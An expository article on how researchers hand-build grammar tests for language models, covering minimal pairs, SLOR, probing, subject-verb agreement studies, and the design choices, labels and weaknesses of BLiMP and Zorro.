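# Manual design and theoretical assumptions in hand-built grammar tests for language models

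## What a hand-built grammar test is and where its author's choices enter

A hand-built grammar test is a set of sentences, labels or questions that researchers prepare to find out whether a language model has a particular piece of grammatical knowledge, such as how a verb agrees with its subject. A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, and so to whole sentences. Developers train it to predict words in large amounts of text without giving it rules of grammar, so researchers have to work out which regularities it has learned. Such a test is a diagnostic task, meaning that it assesses one piece of linguistic knowledge rather than the model's usefulness. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the dominant design for language models, and found that 69% tested English only.

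### From word probabilities to a right or wrong answer

Given the start of a sentence, a language model produces a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) Multiplying the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end, yields the probability of the whole sentence. Such products are minute, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

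$$\log P(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here S is a sentence of n words and w_i is its i-th word. Log probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The cats annoy Tim" against "The cats annoys Tim". The numbers below are invented to show the calculation. The first row shows the probability a model might give each word based on the preceding words, and the second shows the word's overall frequency in text.

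| | The | cats | annoy | annoys | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In context | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| On its own | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |

The acceptable sentence has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.001, or one in ten billion, and a natural log of −23.03. The unacceptable one is ten times less probable, with a log of −25.33. Since −23.03 is the higher number, the model gets this pair right. Its score on a test is the share of pairs it gets right, which would be 50% with guessing.

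A sentence's probability depends on what the sentence is about as well as on its grammar, so a simple cut-off above which every sentence counts as grammatical fails. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability as the result of two hidden causes, which are how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the speaker expressed it without error. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", as one would expect given that Earth has only one moon. When the researchers pooled sentences from five English datasets without regard to their pairing, no score they tried separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical well. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical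 one, never exceeded 0.75. The same models were right about 80% of the time on the ordinary paired comparison.

Some linguists think that pairing sentences gives models an unfair advantage. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports an objection from Evelina Leivada and colleagues that people can judge a sentence without seeing a near-identical one, so the paired format holds people to a higher standard than models. Hu and colleagues answer that if meaning affects probability, we should expect probability to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, whatever the model has learned about grammar. That seems right, but it also makes a test's result depend on how well its author has matched the two sentences, because a pair that differs in meaning as well as grammar no longer isolates the grammar.

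Researchers who want to compare sentences outside such pairs need to correct for length and for rare words. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) illustrates the second problem with two equally fluent sentences, one about France and one about Tuvalu: the 2018 study expects the Tuvalu sentence to get the lower probability merely because the name is rarer. The usual remedy is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012:

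$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\log P(S)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_u(w_i)}{n}$$

P_u is a word's unigram probability, its frequency regardless of context. Using the second row of the table, the unigram logs of each sentence add up to −34.54. SLOR is therefore (−23.03 + 34.54) / 4, or 2.88, for the acceptable sentence and (−25.33 + 34.54) / 4, or 2.30, for the unacceptable one, so the model still passes. If "annoys" were ten times rarer in text than "annoy", the unigram sum for the second sentence would drop to −36.84 and its SLOR would rise to 2.88, tying the two sentences. The model would then pass by raw probability but not by SLOR, because its whole preference for "annoy" would match the difference in frequency.

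### Probes on internal vectors

Minimal pairs belong to the behavioural family of tests, which use only a model's output. The other main family examines the model's internal computations. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each word. Researchers take sentences in which someone has already labelled every word, say as noun or verb, run them through the language model, and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. If the probe succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the vectors contain that information in a form the probe can extract. Labels can also describe whole trees of relations between words, as in the structural probe of John Hewitt and Christopher Manning.

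Of 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues examined, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no clear difference between areas of grammar. Behavioural scores differ sharply by area, which suggests that finding information in the vectors is a poor guide to whether the model uses it to predict words. (A third group of methods, which the review calls mechanistic, examines a model's internal workings and sometimes alters them to see how the output changes.) A probe must also be trained on labelled sentences, and the labels depend on someone's analysis of the language.

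### Why researchers build tests by hand

The standard measure of a language model is perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts ordinary text. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) point out that most sentences are grammatically simple and that neighbouring words provide most of the information needed to predict the next word, so a good perplexity is mainly evidence that the model knows which words go together. They cite a comparison by Ke Tran and colleagues in which the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult subject-verb agreement.

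Marvin and Linzen built their test sentences from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots that a program fills from a word list. They did this instead of searching a corpus because the difficult sentences are scarce there, and the automatic parsers that would find them make more mistakes as the constructions become more complex. Sentences from real text also vary in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused an error. The simplest template is "the", then a singular noun such as "author" or "pilot", then a verb such as "laughs" or "smiles". Filling all the templates with every combination of words produced about 350,000 pairs, with everything controlled except the contrast under test.

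Unacceptable sentences pose a separate problem, because no large collection of them exists. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) had earlier made their own by swapping and replacing words, but came to reject this method because they knew of no obviously unbiased way to do it. Instead, they machine-translated 600 English sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back into English, and kept whatever errors resulted. Researchers using this method don't choose the errors, but Warstadt and colleagues object that they also can't control what kinds appear or how many. Some later tests take a middle course. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) mentions Chinese and Russian sets made by altering real sentences, some from a treebank (a collection annotated with grammatical structure).

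### Construct validity

Even when an author controls the sentences in a test, the test may not measure what the author says it does. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and they developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. A test of agreement has low construct validity if a model can score well on it by choosing the more common verb form.

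Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied the idea to 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. In 43.3% of the articles, the authors had handcrafted new test items. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, from reasoning to code generation, so its percentages may not hold for grammar tests. Some of the percentages also rest on judgment calls. For 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, found 22 recurring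 concerns in 257 papers going back to 1981, including construct validity, doubtful reference labels and the cost of expert annotation.

Researchers call a test biased when a design choice shifts its results in one direction regardless of the model's grammatical knowledge. This differs from the usual meaning of "bias" in public discussion of AI, which is social prejudice.

### Six decisions behind a test

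An author first chooses which areas of grammar to cover, called phenomena, and then which specific contrasts within each, called paradigms, get their own sets of pairs. Linguists make these choices by surveying textbooks and earlier studies, and they may assume that whatever fits the test's format can represent grammar as a whole. The choices affect overall scores. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English pairs, Graichen and colleagues found median scores above 85% for every kind of agreement, and below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning as well as form, such as quantifiers. The same models would score higher overall on a test with a larger share of agreement pairs.

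The author next chooses words and structures, writing the templates and marking each listed word for the features that decide where it may stand. These choices can build in the assumption that the chosen words behave like all the words left out. Marvin and Linzen kept separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects to avoid sentences like "the apple laughs". Even so, their n-gram model, a simple kind that predicts each word from only the few before it, scored just 79% on the easiest agreement pairs. Some of their noun-verb combinations never occurred in its 90 million words of training text, and for those it fell back on the more frequent form of the verb, so its score depended partly on which verbs were on the list.

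What counts as correct depends on theory as well as observation. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, separates grammaticality, a theoretical property that nobody can observe, from acceptability, which speakers report when they rate how natural a sentence sounds. Labelling requires a trained linguist's judgment on each contrast (or, for a probe, a full annotation scheme), and it can rest on the assumption that a sharp line divides good sentences from bad. Lau and colleagues tested this assumption with 100 sentences from a syntax textbook by David Adger, half marked ungrammatical. The ratings they collected online mostly followed the textbook, but they were spread out, and many of the "good" sentences scored below some of the "bad" ones. Textbook labels and speakers' ratings are therefore different standards, and a test author has to pick one. The result does not refute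 a yes-or-no grammar, as the researchers say, since other things affect how a sentence sounds.

The author also decides how to put the question to the model. This means finding the right word to compare or wording a prompt, and the author may assume that only grammar affects the answer. One option is to compare the probabilities of single words, such as "laughs" and "laugh" after "The author". This keeps later words from affecting the result, but it cannot handle "No students have ever lived here" against "Most students have ever lived here", because the sentences differ at the first word and the error only shows at "ever". Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences handles such pairs, but the words after the verb can then affect the result. Warstadt and colleagues note that a model might get "The cats are numerous" right only because "are numerous" is a likelier phrase than "is numerous".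 In their data, the methods gave similar totals, though results for some paradigms diverged. A third option is to ask the model outright whether a sentence is grammatical, which requires it to understand the question.

Computing the score takes little work beyond counting word frequencies, but a fixed formula assumes that one correction suits every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested this assumption for SLOR on 1,450 sentences with human ratings. They used the ratings to estimate how much correction each model needed, instead of subtracting the full unigram term and dividing by length. The correlation between model scores and human ratings rose by up to 0.17 over SLOR. Every model needed less correction for frequency than SLOR applies, and the larger models needed the least, so comparing models of different sizes by SLOR will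 tend to underrate the larger ones. However, fitting the better formula requires collecting human ratings first.

Last, somebody has to check the labels. The manual work is recruiting and paying native speakers, and relying on their majority vote can assume that they speak the same variety of the language as the author and attend to the same contrast. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) calls the label the weak point of a minimal pair. It measures a label's strength by human support, the share of judges who choose the sentence the author intended as acceptable, and treats the label as unsupported when that share is half or less. Language models could check labels far more cheaply. But a checker may share the preferences of the model under test, in which case the pairs that pass the check will be the ones such models already get right.

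## Subject-verb agreement tests and the verbs their authors chose

Subject-verb agreement makes a good test because it depends on the structure of the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Researchers call a noun an attractor if, like "cabinet", it comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong.

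### Sentences from Wikipedia

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million test and training items by searching Wikipedia for present-tense verbs. To test a language model, they gave it the words before the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the verb's singular and plural forms.

This took very little manual work, because the verb form in the original Wikipedia sentence served as the right answer and nobody had to identify the subject. The sentences were also natural, but the researchers had little control over them and relied on an automatic parser to find the ones with attractors. Changing the verb's number doesn't always produce an error, since some English dialects allow both "the group is" and "the group are". Linzen and colleagues judged such cases rare in English. They would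 be common in Turkish, where, as *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) notes, marking number on the verb is optional.

A bigger problem was that most natural sentences are easy. A network trained to predict the verb's number from only the common nouns before it had an error rate of just 4.2%. The language model that Linzen and colleagues trained had an error rate of 6.78%, and it did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors. It was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was the leading design before transformers. A far larger model from Google still had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. An LSTM trained directly on the agreement task had an overall error rate of only 0.83%, so Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words is not enough to learn agreement.

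### Nonsense sentences

In a natural sentence, a model can also choose the correct verb from the meaning of the words. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, give the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) shows how much such associations can help by varying how predictably subjects and verbs were paired in a model's training text. On test sentences that reused those pairings but contained misleading nouns, accuracy was poor after training on loose pairings and approached 100% after training on predictable ones.

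To remove these cues, Gulordava and colleagues replaced every content word in treebank sentences from four languages with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb must still be singular, but the sentence's meaning doesn't help the model choose the singular form.

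A program replaced the words, but it needed treebanks that linguists had already annotated, and those are small. To make the cases hard, the researchers required at least three words between the two agreeing words. They also required at least ten singular and ten plural examples of each construction. That left 41 English sentences from two constructions, and each sentence had nine nonsense versions. The method also ignores which verbs can take an object, so it damages grammar as well as meaning.

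Their LSTM was right on 81.0% of the original English sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. In Italian, where they also tested people, the model fell from 92.1% to 85.5% and the people from 94.5% to 88.4%. People lost about as much accuracy as the model, so a drop of this size is weak evidence that the model relied on meaning in a way that people don't.

The English average also hides two opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause stood between subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the test was to match two verbs joined by a conjunction. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low starting accuracy in the second case to ambiguous original sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun. With only 41 sentences, a few of these are enough to change the average.

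Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on the 2016 Wikipedia test, where it did almost as well as the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on agreement. Gulordava's group credits more careful tuning but could not say which differences mattered. The earlier conclusion therefore seems to apply to particular models, not to word prediction in general.

### Templates and thirteen verbs

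Marvin and Linzen returned to sentences that make sense, using templates to keep tight control over their structure. The templates also made hard examples plentiful, yielding 44,800 items for agreement across an object relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". The LSTM scored 50% on these items, no better than guessing, while people scored 85%. Marvin and Linzen suspect that Gulordava and colleagues got higher scores because the treebank they used contained few sentences this difficult.

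The authors chose every word by hand, which limited the variety. Only 13 verbs change number across all the agreement templates: "be", "laugh", "swim", "smile", "bring", "interest", "know", "like", "enjoy", "write", "admire", "hate" and "love". The tens of thousands of items don't add variety, because they recombine the same few words.

The choice of verbs affected the scores. The LSTM averaged 94% on the simplest template, but its accuracy was 100% on "is" and "are" and only 60% on "swims". Marvin and Linzen suggest that "swims" may be harder because it is less frequent. Four of the seven endings in that template's word list are "be" with an adjective, such as "is tall", so the model's best verb appears in more than half of the items. With only "laugh", "swim" and "smile" on the list, the average would have been about 86%.

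### Two questions and two scores

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argue that a score based on so few verbs mixes up two questions: whether the model can conjugate any verb in a given sentence, including verbs it would never use there (systematicity), and whether the verbs it would actually produce are correct (likely behaviour). The score overstates systematicity if the model has mastered only the listed verbs, and it may understate likely behaviour if the model makes mistakes on those verbs but would normally use others.

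They kept the existing templates and replaced the verbs with a list of 3,562. The list combines the 1,000 most frequent verbs in a large corpus of American English, 1,951 words tagged as verbs in the Penn Treebank and 3,250 verbs from a website's "Giant Verb List". Merging lists takes much less linguistic judgment than writing templates, but it introduced some errors, such as "the", "tandy" and "attention" in the published portion of the list.

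Let c be the sentence without its verb, or just the part before the verb for a model that reads from left to right. Let L be the list of verbs, and for each verb ℓ let ℓ₊ be the form that agrees with the subject and ℓ₋ the form that doesn't. The equally weighted score, EW, is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable:

$$\mathrm{EW}(c)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\mathbf{1}\left[P(\ell_+\mid c)>P(\ell_-\mid c)\right]$$

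The bold 1 stands for one when the statement in brackets is true and zero when it is false. The standard test uses the same formula with only the template's own verbs on the list. The model-weighted score, MW, adds up probabilities instead of counting verbs:

$$\mathrm{MW}(c)=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in L}P(\ell_+\mid c)}{\sum_{\ell\in L}\left[P(\ell_+\mid c)+P(\ell_-\mid c)\right]}$$

This is the chance that the model produces a correct form, given that it produces one of the listed verbs in one of these two forms. Researchers average both scores over all the test sentences.

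Newman and colleagues illustrate the difference with "The keys to the cabinet", followed by a form of "be" or "exist". The four probabilities in their example don't come from a real model.

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

If the template's author chose only "be", the standard score is 1.0, because 0.6 is more than 0.1. EW is 0.5, because the model gets "be" right and "exist" wrong. MW is (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.7.

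A standard score can also be too low, as it was for BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the standard test used the verbs "like", "hate" and "love". BERT gave "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes", so it got two of the three verbs right and scored 0.67. But the verbs it found most probable were "meet", "encounter" and "see", and it gave the correct form of each a higher probability than the incorrect one, with 0.20 for "meets" and 0.048 for "meet".

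On those three verbs alone, EW would be 1 and MW would be 0.78. MW is lower because any probability on a wrong form reduces it, even when the right form is more probable. EW and MW therefore differ in strictness as well as in which verbs they emphasise, and Newman and colleagues warn against comparing MW directly with the other two scores.

### What the longer list changed

The table gives some of their results. BERT cased is the version of BERT that distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. A sentential complement is a clause that serves as the object of another verb, such as "the officer smiles" in "The bankers knew the officer smiles".

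| Test sentences | Model | Standard | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | BERT cased | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| In a sentential complement | BERT cased | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Across an object relative clause | BERT cased | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BLiMP agreement items | BERT cased | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
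| | GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

EW is below the standard score in every row, so the hand-picked verbs made the models look more systematic than they were. In sentential complements, BERT got a third of the verbs wrong, but 92% of the probability it gave to the listed verbs went to correct forms. Its mistakes were mostly on verbs it would rarely produce. Newman and colleagues checked this by scoring probable and improbable verbs separately. On object relative clauses, BERT's EW was over 94% for verbs in the top 90% of the model's probability and under 80% for verbs in the bottom 0.001%. Across all models and constructions, scores on unlikely verbs dropped by up to 40%.

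EW could include only verbs whose two forms are both single tokens in a model's vocabulary, because BERT fills one gap with one token. That left 980 of the 3,562 verbs for BERT cased and 1,265 for GPT-2, so the scores of different models are not comparable. Single-token words also tend to be common, so the full list would probably have produced lower scores. Michaelov and Arnett (2025) offer some support for this in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*. They followed small models through training and found that agreement generally came later for verbs like "admire", whose singular form takes two tokens.

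Another limit is that many English verbs are also nouns. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues considered adding up the probabilities of all verbs but chose not to, partly for this reason. GPT-2 predicts the verb from only the words to its left, so after "The officer" it may give probability to "experience" because the sentence could continue "experience is overwhelming". This lowers both of GPT-2's scores, even though it is not an agreement error.

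Newman and colleagues raise the problem only for models that read from left to right. It may also affect BERT in sentential complements, where a noun can complete the sentence. For example, "The bankers knew the pilot program" is grammatical, and "program" is on the verb list. This could partly explain why EW is so low for that construction in every model they tested.

It is also unclear what a good EW score would be. Many of the 3,562 verbs make no sense in a given template, and nobody measured how well people do on the same sentences. The Italian speakers in the 2018 experiment made more mistakes when the words were nonsense, so a perfect score may be too much to expect of a model. But an EW of 0.67 is far below what those speakers' overall results would lead us to expect.

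### Rare and unlikely verbs in newer models

BERT and GPT-2 are old and small by current standards. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested ten newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families. Seven were base models, which have had no extra training in following instructions. White and Arase made three new versions of BLiMP's pairs, keeping the grammar and changing the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The common replacements occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones roughly 16 to 160 times per billion.

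The base models' average accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 83.4% with common words, 87.2% with rare words and 85.8% with very rare ones, so rarity did not lower it overall. Rarity did lower accuracy where the test required knowledge about individual verbs. On one set of pairs that depends on which verbs can be made passive, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8%.

The agreement total again combines rises and falls in accuracy. Between common and very rare words, accuracy fell by two to three points on the two sets with regular plurals, but rose from 66.3% to 74.7% on sentences with an attractor in a relative clause. White and Arase think that common words can accidentally form familiar sequences that mislead the model. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", they suggest, "sergeants have" is familiar enough to favour the wrong verb form. The very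 rare counterpart, "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has whopped some galangals", has no such sequence. If they are right, some of the errors on ordinary agreement tests come from the author's choice of nouns.

These results do not settle whether Newman and colleagues' finding still holds, for two reasons. The smaller problem is that a word that is rare in text can be likely in a particular sentence, and a common word can be unlikely. The very rare sentences do contain many unlikely combinations, however. White and Arase extracted word pairs from them, such as a verb and its object, and 86.3% of those pairs never occur in a large corpus of American English. The more serious problem is that the word that has to agree is often "has" or "have", as in both examples above. White and Arase left such words unchanged, so these items do not test whether a model can conjugate the rare verb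 itself.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, measured rarity more directly, by counting how often each word appeared in a model's own training text. They tested 16 small models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Their agreement pairs vary the noun, as in "The strategist analyzes" against "The strategists analyzes", and cover pronouns and determiners as well as verbs. In the models trained on 10 million words, accuracy for rare words dropped by 12.6 points on agreement and 31.9 points on word meaning. In the 100-million-word models, the correlation between a word's frequency and the agreement score was weaker and no longer statistically significant. More training text seems to make agreement less dependent on having seen the noun often.

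In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how models represent singular and plural internally. Working mainly with Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2, they found internal features that mark a noun as plural. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model switch to singular verbs, and results were similar in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. A feature that controls "are", "do" and "have" alike looks more like a general rule than separate rules for each verb. Mistakes on unlikely verbs may therefore arise at a later step, when the model has to connect "plural" to the right form of a word that was rare in its training data.

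An author's choice of verbs can also determine what kind of error a test finds. Michaelov and Arnett tested models of 14 million to 410 million parameters at many points in training. Early on, the models gave a higher probability to the more frequent form of each verb, whatever the subject. For "be" that form is "is", and for the other verbs it is the plural, such as "admire". A test of these early models that used only "be" would find that they handle singular subjects well and fail on plural ones, while a test that used only "admire" would find the reverse. The average across conditions hardly changed in this period, so it showed neither pattern.

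None of these studies applies EW to a leading model of 2026. The newer results make a large general failure of agreement on rare words unlikely, at least in models the size of Llama 3.1, but the specific weakness on improbable verbs remains untested in those models. Some researchers have stopped relying on a handful of verbs. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, still uses Marvin and Linzen's templates to test agreement but adds up probability over about 1,100 pairs of verb forms, much as MW does.

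## BLiMP: 67,000 sentence pairs drawn from textbook grammar

Most early tests of this kind covered agreement and perhaps one or two other areas of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to test many areas of English in the same way. It has 67 paradigms of 1,000 sentence pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena. In a review by Graichen and colleagues, 29 of the 42 studies that used a benchmark used BLiMP.

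### Templates and a marked-up vocabulary

Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, whereas Marvin and Linzen had used fewer than 200. The team labeled every entry by hand with the grammatical and semantic features the program needed to combine words sensibly.

One pair contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a context such as a negation or a question. The template leaves the verb phrase open, so the program can draw any verb and add an object if the verb needs one. The same verb phrase goes into both sentences.

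The method produces some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues consider these harmless because both members of a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues question this in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), citing evidence that implausible content may affect how people judge a sentence's form, even when they only have to choose between two sentences.

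### Textbooks, equal length and one dialect

Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that linguists have no agreed list of the core phenomena of English. They surveyed several syntax textbooks and took a topic's regular appearance as an informal sign that linguists consider it central. The topic also had to fit a template and allow pairs of sentences that have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one.

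These conditions considerably narrowed BLiMP's coverage of some phenomena. Ellipsis, for example, leaves out words that the listener can supply, which usually shortens the sentence. BLiMP therefore covers only special cases within noun phrases, such as "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few". Several models match or outscore people on these pairs, but Graichen and colleagues suspect that the errors are just easy to detect.

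BLiMP tests only one of Noam Chomsky's three principles of binding, which concern what pronouns can refer to. Principle A says, roughly, that a word like "himself" must refer to something in its own clause, which rules out "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". Principle B prevents "him" in "Carlos helped him" from meaning Carlos, and Principle C does the same for "he" in "He said that Carlos left". Both of those sentences are fine if the pronoun refers to someone else, so testing Principles B and C would require marking who the pronoun refers to. BLiMP's format has no way to do that, which means a high score on binding is evidence about Principle A only.

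The labels also assume one variety of English. The main text of the BLiMP paper calls it mainstream American English, while the appendix refers to mainstream US and UK English. Some speakers accept "Suzy don't lie", which BLiMP would count as an error, and Warstadt and colleagues warn that the test could penalise a model that follows another dialect. The model's score would look like a failure to learn agreement, even though it may have learned the agreement system in its training text. Several paradigms also rely on the typical gender of names. The test treats "Mary hugged himself" as unacceptable and avoids the singular "themself".

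The more paradigms a phenomenon has, the more it counts towards the total score. Argument structure, which concerns what kinds of subject and object a verb allows, has nine paradigms, and ellipsis has two. For completeness, the linguists often tested both ways of breaking a rule, so "that chairs" and "those chair" belong to separate paradigms. As a result, the three kinds of agreement, on which models do best, account for 16 of the 67 paradigms and 24% of the total score.

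### What the crowd checked

The team paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels. Twenty people judged five pairs from each of the 67 paradigms, for a total of 6,700 judgments. Workers earned $0.25 for every five judgments, so the check cost about $335. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that five judgments took one to two minutes, which puts the total working time between 22 and 45 hours.

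In describing their method, Warstadt and colleagues give no such figure for the experts who wrote the templates and marked the vocabulary. If marking each entry took two minutes, to take a hypothetical figure, the 3,000 entries would have taken 100 hours, not counting the templates. They suggest that earlier tests covered so few phenomena because targeted pairs take so much labour.

A $335 check covered 335 pairs, or 0.5% of the total. The majority of workers agreed with the label on 323 of them (96.4%). A paradigm stayed in the test if the majority agreed on at least four of its five checked pairs, and the team dropped two that failed.

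Individual workers agreed with the labels less often, at 88.6%, and in some paradigms much less. One such paradigm pairs "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" with "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain". People agreed with its labels 61% of the time. GPT-2 scored 35%, but it is hard to say how much of that is a failure of grammar, because many native speakers also chose the "wrong" sentence.

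### Scores then and now

The table gives some of the first results as percentages. The 5-gram model, trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text, predicts each word from the four before it. Anaphor agreement requires "herself" rather than "himself" after "Katherine". Island effects are limits on where in a sentence a question word can come from. "Which is John fixing bikes?" is unacceptable because it breaks one of these limits.

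| | Paradigms | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phenomena | 67 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Argument structure | 9 | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Island effects | 8 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

Warstadt and colleagues also trained two older designs, an LSTM and Transformer-XL, on increasing amounts of text. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that these models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to reach human-like performance on the hardest phenomena, including islands. But RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT, came within two points of people on six of the 12 phenomena, including islands, after training on about 30 billion words, less than a billionth as much text. The estimate may have been right for the two older designs, but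 it was a poor guide to what other models could learn from text alone.

By July 2025, the best model in Graichen and colleagues' review matched or exceeded human performance in seven of the 11 categories they compared. The average overall score across the studies was only 72%, probably because many of them tested models that were small or trained on little text. Models that read in both directions scored about nine points higher than those that read from left to right. Newer models aren't always far ahead. The 2026 base models that White and Arase tested averaged 83.4% on agreement with common words, compared with 89.0% for GPT-2 on BLiMP's original words.

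An "above human" score on BLiMP means that a model agreed with the authors' own labels more often than individual speakers did. GPT-2 did so on anaphor agreement, scoring 99.6%, but the speakers' misses include slips of attention. The overall gap between GPT-2 and people depends on which human figure is used. The studies of small models discussed below mostly use the individual figure of 88.6%, but Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority figure of 96.4% might be more accurate. Overall, GPT-2 scored 7 points below the individual figure and 15 below the majority figure.

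### Solving the test by word position

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that a model can succeed on many of these pairs without using any grammar. To show this, they wrote a simple rule for every paradigm in BLiMP and in Zorro, a related test.

Philip Huebner and colleagues built Zorro in 2021 for models trained on speech to children. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) describes it as having 23 paradigms of 2,000 pairs each. According to *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Huebner's team went through the vocabulary of their own model, BabyBERTa, picked out whole words by hand and balanced their frequency across three training collections. This prevents failures caused merely by unfamiliar words, but it also fits the test to one model's vocabulary.

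The simple rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, higher than GPT-2's BLiMP score. One BLiMP paradigm pairs "Should Monica ever grin?" with "Monica should ever grin." The rule is to choose the sentence whose first word is on a list of 14 verbs such as "should", "is" and "did". It is right about 97% of the time and doesn't involve the word "ever", which the pair is supposed to test.

The rule for Zorro checks whether a sentence's second word ends in "s" and whether the third word from the end, counting the full stop as a word, is "are", "were" or "do". It accepts the sentence if both or neither are true. For example, it accepts "the lie on the foot is flat .", where "lie" is a noun, because neither is true. Changing "lie" to "lies" makes only the first true, so the rule rejects the sentence. This rule scored 98.4% without identifying the subject, and its few errors came from two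 irregular plurals, "feet" and "children".

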